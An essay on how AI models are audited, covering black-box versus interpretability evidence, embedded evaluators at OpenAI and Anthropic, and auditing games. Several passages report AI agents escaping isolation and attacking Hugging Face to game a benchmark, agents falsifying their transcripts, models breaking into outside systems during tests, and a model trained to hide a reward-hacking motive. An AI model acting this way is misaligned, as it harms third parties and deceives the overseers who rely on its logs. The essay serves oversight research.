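Cathy O'Neil does black-box audits of algorithms at her own company. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she responds to the five limitations of such audits that Casper and colleagues list. She says all five are wrong, though for three of them she accepts the factual claim and denies that it describes a flaw.

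The first limitation is that auditors can't foresee how a system will treat unusual inputs, so they use rules of thumb to choose tests. O'Neil replies that instead of choosing tests, she gets all the historical data that a company will provide or a regulator can demand, and looks at how the system treated real people. This is a strong answer for a bias audit of a hiring or lending system, because the records contain the decisions at issue. One reader of the post worried that such records also contain confounding factors, but that is a familiar statistical problem that inspecting the model would not remove. A general model awaiting release has no such history, and a predecessor's records may not include a rare kind of misuse or a trigger that nobody has entered. O'Neil's audits also rely on more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, since an ordinary user can't see how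 a system treated everyone else.

Casper and colleagues also object that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave it to others to find out where. She gives the example of an audit of the health company Optum, where the point was to show that the company's algorithm treated Black patients badly. This division of labour also works for a general model if the audit covers the whole product, but not if the claim under audit is about one component, such as whether the weights would be safe if stolen and run without the company's filters.

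The third limitation is that a system can pass a discrimination test while its reasoning stays flawed. O'Neil says that auditors don't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, and she would use several tests. This is hard to fault in a bias audit, because a refusal harms applicants whatever reasoning produced it. Consistent passes are less reassuring with an advanced model, because a model that recognises tests may pass them all and behave differently in use. O'Neil's own audits largely avoid this problem because they examine past decisions about real people rather than responses to tests.

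The fourth limitation is that methods for explaining a model from its outputs are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues treat this as a reason to examine the model's internals. O'Neil instead says that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm. Her post gives no evidence about explanations drawn from a model's activations, and better tools could prove her wrong about those.

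O'Neil's last reply applies to every kind of system. Casper and colleagues complain that black-box tests give little help in fixing failures, and she answers that auditors shouldn't be fixing them. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find faults, or to find only the ones that can be repaired. They disagree about what audits are for, and no advance in interpretability would settle that. If O'Neil is right, a detailed account of a model's mechanisms is for the developer's engineers, and it belongs in an audit file only where it bears on whether the system is safe or fair.

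### Why outcomes might come first

O'Neil's position extends beyond bias audits. A system harms people through what it does, such as refusing a loan, giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a file. If two systems behaved identically in every situation, an auditor concerned with harm would have no reason to pass one and fail the other. The model's internals then matter only as evidence of behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Some rules are exceptions because they can restrict the reasons for a decision as well as its result. If a law bars a lender from considering an applicant's religion, acceptable outcomes alone do not prove compliance.

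Outputs are also easier for outsiders to check. Once a model is on sale, a journalist or regulator can send it the same prompts as the auditor and read the replies. They would need open weights or the developer's cooperation to repeat a finding about activations, as well as the skill to use interpretability tools. This matters a lot in a third-party audit because its purpose is to save people from having to take the developer's word. The advantage is smaller when only a specialist can judge the output, as with advice on biology, or when the developer has changed the model since the audit.

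Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published Ryan Greenblatt's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* in April 2025. Greenblatt argues that such evidence has to "bottom out" in behaviour that many people can understand. He imagines researchers who train an add-on to report honestly what a model expects its actions to cause. The add-on reports that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the people in charge would take costly steps, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiment supported the method extremely well. He expects the same reaction if a deception probe activates when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape.

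This is a prediction about people, and a finding could be correct and still fail to persuade them. People do act on measurements they don't understand, such as blood tests. But doctors trust blood tests because researchers compared the results with what happened to patients. This somewhat supports Greenblatt, who accepts internal evidence if it predicts the model's behaviour well.

He also sees other uses for internal methods. They could lead researchers to an input on which the model visibly does something terrible, though he warns that with enough searching almost any model might look bad. They could also support one interpretation of an act of sabotage over another. And an internal finding could trigger a commitment the parties made beforehand, perhaps in a binding contract. This last use suits a standard report, because an auditor and a developer could agree before testing which probe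 result would require further investigation, so they wouldn't have to settle that afterwards.

### Doubts among interpretability researchers

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering how a network computes its answers), argued in 2025, in a personal capacity, against his earlier belief that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Supporters of that belief reason that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda thinks they hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. The tools miss things, researchers have no known right answer to check an explanation against, and a model's tidy structures seem to come with a long tail of special cases. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the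 tools can't interpret.

The hardest problem Nanda raises for auditors is proving that something is absent. He is more hopeful that interpretability could expose a misaligned model than that it could confirm that a safe one is safe. To conclude that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would need to know how much of the model they must understand, and whether 99 per cent would be enough. Today's tools miss features, but proving absence would be difficult even with much better ones. Nanda admits that he is not very confident in his forecast of the research, especially since AI systems may soon do much of it.

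He doesn't think behavioural methods are highly reliable either, at least against AI far more capable than people, but he thinks researchers can strengthen them considerably. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model believes it is not being tested, question many copies separately and compare their answers, fine-tune the model to be more forthcoming, or have another model read its reasoning. Some of these techniques need more than black-box access, even though the evidence they produce is behavioural, so an auditor can believe that audits should rest on behaviour and still ask the developer for deep access.

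Nanda's team had already reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained one set of probes on a small number of SAE features and another on the raw activations, then tested both on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) of kinds absent from the training data. The SAE probes did worse than the ordinary linear probes trained on raw activations, which performed surprisingly well. The team had expected the SAE probes to be less prone to picking up accidental patterns. The SAEs did help the team find misleading patterns in the dataset, which the researchers removed before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the linear probes too. Based on these and other groups' negative results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority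 "for the moment".

The winning method also reads activations, so the experiment favours a simple internal tool over an elaborate one rather than supporting behavioural tests. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the result with Nanda, however, argued that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses it to understand anything. He also thought that even a perfect SAE might have lost this contest, so the result was little evidence about SAEs in particular. Nanda answered that several failures together had changed his mind, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

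In an audit report, how well a tool detects its target matters more than what the tool is called. An auditor should check whether an SAE outperforms a probe before giving its list of features any weight, even though the list looks more like an explanation than the probe's score does.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the aim of mechanistic interpretability. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

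Hendrycks and Hiscott list interpretability methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months tracing a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the circuit's performance fell when the task's format changed slightly.

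The argument from size is a strong objection in principle to any short document that claims to explain a whole model. It is much weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a probe separates two kinds of prompt, because such a claim doesn't require compressing the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, so they don't want auditors to ignore internals. Hendrycks helped develop that approach and is not a neutral judge of its rivals, but his objection is to one way of studying internals and is compatible with using probes and steering.

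### What the sceptics have said since

In December 2025 the DeepMind team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). The team was disappointed with its own and others' attempts at ambitious reverse-engineering. It wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models acting in complex environments with long written reasoning. It recommended starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's reasoning, which are the simplest methods, and using more complicated ones only when those fail.

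Two of those four methods use activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda cited Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of how simple internal methods can be useful for safety. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that safety needs a portfolio of methods. Nanda has become more sceptical about fully understanding models and more positive about internal detectors that need little compute. Hendrycks responded to the DeepMind announcement by saying that the outcome had been foreseeable. He is not known to have softened his view in 2026.

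The most optimistic claim of 2026 did not change Nanda's view much. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He calls his claim a working hypothesis and extends it to language models.

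Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review* reporting. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports his complaint that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, he leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter, which an auditor would need to know before explaining a model's decision.

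Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned towards safety work that is useful now or will be within about 18 months. But he worries that behavioural methods, which rely on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

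This weakens one of the behavioural methods that Nanda recommends, reading a model's written reasoning, but an auditor can still observe that a model deleted a file. Lindsey is defending the kind of research he leads, but the trend he describes is measurable, and it could change how much weight each kind of evidence deserves even without a breakthrough in interpretability.

### Coverage and independent evidence

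Defenders of internal evidence reply first that behavioural tests cover too few inputs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error, whereas looking inside the model might one day let them block all jailbreaks systematically. If a model passes n tests drawn at random from ordinary use, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million daily conversations. This bound does not apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

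Today's internal tools don't close this gap. A probe or an SAE reads the activations that a particular input produces, so it too covers only the inputs someone tries, though it may detect a problem on an input where the output looks fine. Sampling will always have this limit. Avoiding it would require an analysis of the weights that holds for all inputs, which nobody can do for a leading model, so Amodei's hope concerns future tools.

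The better reply is that internal evidence can help even if it is unreliable by itself. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 unsafe models, and an internal detector, used alone, misses half. If their misses are unrelated, only 10 unsafe models get past both. If the detector also misses all 20 models that the tests miss, it adds only false alarms. Nanda relies on the same reasoning when he calls interpretability one layer among several, because a weak signal is worth having if its errors differ from those of the other layers.

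Researchers can test whether they do differ by planting known faults in models and comparing the methods. Marks suggests that internal tools might have an advantage in determining whether a model gives correct answers because it believes them or because it expects the user to believe them. Both motives produce the same output whenever the user is right, so behavioural tests can separate them only with questions on which the user is wrong and the evaluator knows the truth. Another participant in that exchange doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into building the data as into interpretability.

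Chris Potts of Stanford defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, though he dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. He argues that one can criticise particular techniques but can hardly deny that analysing networks is useful, since sustained study of attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that relate tokens to each other, has led to many improvements. That is a good reason to fund the research, but an auditor needs evidence that a particular tool finds faults the behavioural tests would have missed, without raising more false alarms than the audit can handle.

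## The case for giving evaluators access instead of a report

Several organisations that evaluate AI models think that who decides what an auditor examines matters more than whether the evidence is internal or behavioural. If a developer writes the report, it also chooses the questions, and outsiders can only check the answers it gives. This would be true of a report on internal mechanisms however reliable interpretability became. These organisations want to send their own people into the company instead.

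An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed the idea, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The first results suggest that evaluators can learn things this way that they would not learn from a document, although developers still control much of what evaluators see and publish.

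### What a developer's document leaves out

A reporting form can require a developer to disclose how it chose its evidence, but readers still see only the evidence it chose. Suppose a company reports that a deception probe flagged nothing on 500 prompts, and adds that its own staff wrote them. Readers would know to be cautious, but they couldn't find out what the probe would have done on other prompts, or on a version of the model from a month earlier. An evaluator given access inside the company could test both.

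Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint (a saved version of its weights) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, models may recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

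Only the third gives interpretability a special role. The first two count equally against behavioural tests and a report on the released model's internals, because neither would cover earlier versions or the company's monitoring.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which concerns models that covertly pursue unintended goals ("scheming"), the organisation lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to keep building advanced models safely:

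1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests and adversarial probing suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Outsiders can test the second claim on a finished model. The first and third are about the past, and checking them takes training data and logs that only the developer has. The developer could summarise those records, but readers would have to trust the summary. Interpretability could help most with the fourth claim, since a model's activations might reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in its output.

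Apollo Research still wants developers to put their safety claims in writing. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators start from those written claims, try to verify or falsify them, and then report publicly. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

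Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. It still argues for outside evaluators, partly because they can specialise. Detecting scheming isn't central to building a product, so Apollo expects an outside body to build up the necessary skills and use them at several companies. It also says that an outsider can review sensitive internal material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. That would suit developers, but the public would be trusting the evaluator instead of the company, with no more evidence than before.

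Preparing to show records to outsiders can also expose gaps in them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

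### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of outsiders working inside an AI developer followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacks seem to have been aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark scored the agents' work.

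METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and the company invited them back for two more days to clarify these and run further experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI had them return in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The visits totaled six days, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

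The return visits are good evidence for giving evaluators access. A reader of OpenAI's account might have suspected that data was missing, but the investigators could say what data they needed and then analyse it. METR thinks the broader datasets greatly increased the report's scientific value.

The three-person team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. This was too much for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI supplied unusually high usage limits and free credits, and the team used roughly $400,000 worth of credits. Without that computing capacity, access to the transcripts would have been much less useful.

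Some agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. An auditor therefore can't assume that a developer's logs are accurate, even if the developer hands them over honestly.

The investigators were limited to an agreed scope, within which they gave preliminary answers to seven questions, including the sequence of events, how the agents collaborated, and why they joined an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which it had not seen before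 publication. Its investigation is therefore much better evidence about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI could have foreseen it.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

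METR has since described what independent investigators of such incidents would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the list includes:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events
- interviews with staff
- permission to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training

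For a still more thorough inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would require retraining a model without them, which few outsiders could afford unless the developer provided the computing power. Searching the training data would have helped show whether the agents had behaved similarly before, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded in August.

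### Anthropic's risk reports with and without internal data

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report with a detailed argument about how dangerous its models are. METR has reviewed several sections with access to varying amounts of other evidence, which allows a rough comparison between reading a developer's document and seeing the data behind it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR thought the argument inadequate because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR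 would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

The document was weak, but its conclusion was probably right, and the evidence that made up for the weakness did not come from an embedded evaluator. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material for the review, but METR does not cite it as the reason for agreeing with the conclusion.

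In its 186-page August report, Anthropic considered whether AI had doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed up the work. It treats such a doubling as an early warning. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company concluded that the threshold had not yet been met, but acknowledged being less confident in this judgement.

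METR then reviewed two sections on very different terms. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators and expected the terms of later work to be different.

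For the November review, on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development.

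The October and November reviews cover different subjects, so the difference between them can't be credited to access. It is more useful to compare Anthropic's August statement that it had not reached the threshold with METR's judgement, based on internal data, that it might have. Readers of the public report would have had little basis for challenging Anthropic's statement. Access let METR form its own view, though it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. METR's judgement did not depend on activations, and a report on the model's internals would not have shown whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

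Readers of METR's assessment are in a similar position to readers of Anthropic's report. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Outsiders can therefore learn how much is missing but can't judge whether METR weighed it correctly.

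This had been much less of a problem a few months earlier. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and their subjects differed. But evaluators with deeper access are likely to see more trade secrets, so the evidence that most influences them may also be the hardest to publish.

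### The terms that evaluators asked for

Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for independent evaluators put pressure on its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. Six days later more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Stephen Casper and Miles Brundage, the lead authors of the papers on black-box access and frontier AI auditing. The letter asks for at least five things:

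1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators.** Companies should admit more than one organisation and let them say where their conclusions differ.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' data, and only for a limited time.
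4. **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering findings.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The fifth condition resembles a principle that Apollo Research had proposed in May for access to a model's internals. Under that principle, outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators use, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This would stop a developer from publishing a finding based on activations while giving outsiders only a chat window to check it.

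OpenAI issued its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's safety claims were wrong, since people may be relying on those claims.

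### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
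| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score on a task) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
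| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor, debug and align models | Model internals, which it will analyse on its own platform |

The pilots are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks starting in early December and hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that the parties select. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

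Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

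The second restriction is serious because Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and that committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. It has no right to appeal to a body outside the OpenAI group.

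Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the use of evidence from conversations, which is the kind a document is least likely to contain.

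Critics said this falls short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because staff can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

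Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics about the broken promise but welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. The pilots let outsiders examine training records and unreleased models, which no model card or system card would allow. But outsiders can't yet pursue a question without restriction, which was the main argument for giving them access.

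### Goodfire's role

Goodfire, the company where Nick Cammarata works, is the only one of the four whose stated task is to study a model's internals. It will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI, but they will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

OpenAI describes Goodfire's objective as helping to monitor, debug and align training runs. On that description, the work is not a third-party audit, because there is no stated claim or standard to check. Apollo, by contrast, has four claims to test, and Transluce has a set of OpenAI's evaluations to judge. Cathy O'Neil's objection to auditors who also fix things applies to Goodfire. If it helped OpenAI repair a fault and later had to say whether the model was safe, it would be judging its own work.

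According to a report by *The Information* that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But it may still hope for another offer, from OpenAI or one of OpenAI's competitors, and harsh public findings could make that less likely.

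Failed talks do not breach the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, which concerns ownership, governance and other significant business. But under that condition evaluators should also disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest, and failed talks are an obvious one to disclose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company has at least recognised the issue.

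Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, and is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. An auditor given a Goodfire finding from this project should treat it as the developer's evidence, produced with expert outside help, and check it accordingly. The project would be closer to an audit if OpenAI first stated a falsifiable claim, such as that a particular probe detects reward hacking at a given false-alarm rate, and let Goodfire publish the result either way. METR or Apollo could then rerun the probe on checkpoints they already have permission to use, if OpenAI also let them read activations.

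The division of labour in these pilots weakens the idea that access alone will bring internal evidence into audits. Three organisations will give outside judgements, and OpenAI describes their work mostly in terms of behaviour, written reasoning and company records. The organisation with the most direct view of the model's internals is working mainly for the developer.

### Few evaluators and close relationships

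An access-based system needs evaluators, and there are few of them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, calls the third-party ecosystem for leading models "relatively nascent". One organization, METR, took part in the February pilot at four companies, the Hugging Face investigation, the November assessment of Anthropic and the new agreement with OpenAI. Apollo sees an advantage in one body working at many developers, because it can build expertise that no single company would. But a mistake in that body's methods would recur at every developer it visits. Most customers, insurers and smaller regulators will never be able to send evaluators, so they will depend on whatever the evaluators or the company write.

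Evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models. METR says in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that it was aware a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. It admits this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

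Evaluators' dependence on the company for access is a problem even if everyone is honest. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator again without suing anyone or cutting any funding. The open letter's protections against retaliation would be hard to enforce here, because the company could always give another reason. A legal duty to admit evaluators would help more, as long as the company could not choose which ones. Outsiders can criticise a document without risking their access, but they can't see what was left out of it.

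### Findings that others can check

Embedded evaluators also write reports, and readers need to know how far to trust those reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions of an evaluation, and Transluce will use it to document the terms under which it worked. That documentation and METR's redaction statements improve on the reports scored by Staufer and colleagues, which disclosed very little about access or integrity.

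Disclosing the terms of an evaluation doesn't make its findings reproducible. If an embedded evaluator trains a probe on an unreleased checkpoint and concludes that the model recognises when it is being tested, a second evaluator would need the fields of an internal-mechanism report to repeat the work, from the exact checkpoint to the false-alarm rate. Access changes who chooses the test and who fills in those fields, but the evaluator still has to record the same information.

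Confidentiality makes this harder, because a developer may want to redact those details. The evaluator could write two versions, a redacted one for the public and a complete one for a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms. The second evaluator could repeat the analysis and publish whether it got the same result. Transluce already has to prepare a complete version for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but a board committee is unlikely to repeat the analysis itself, for example by retraining a probe. Giving that version to another embedded organisation would add little risk of a leak if its staff already worked inside the company, and it would let readers rely on more than one evaluator's word.

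## Whether looking inside finds what behavioural tests miss

Internal evidence is worth collecting if it reveals faults that behavioural tests would have missed. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which they train a known fault into a model, teach the model to hide it, and compare how often auditors with different tools find it. In the best-known early game, the teams that could look inside the model did well. In larger experiments since then, internal tools have had small or inconsistent advantages over good behavioural testing, and often none.

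### The auditing game of 2025

Sam Marks and colleagues described that early game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). As the target, they trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's answers during training, and it sometimes scores bad answers highly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the target was first trained on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to conceal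 why. An auditor could quite easily notice the target adding chocolate to recipes, but had to find the motive behind it to win.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its motive, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the fourth had only black-box access. One method that worked was to inspect which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active.

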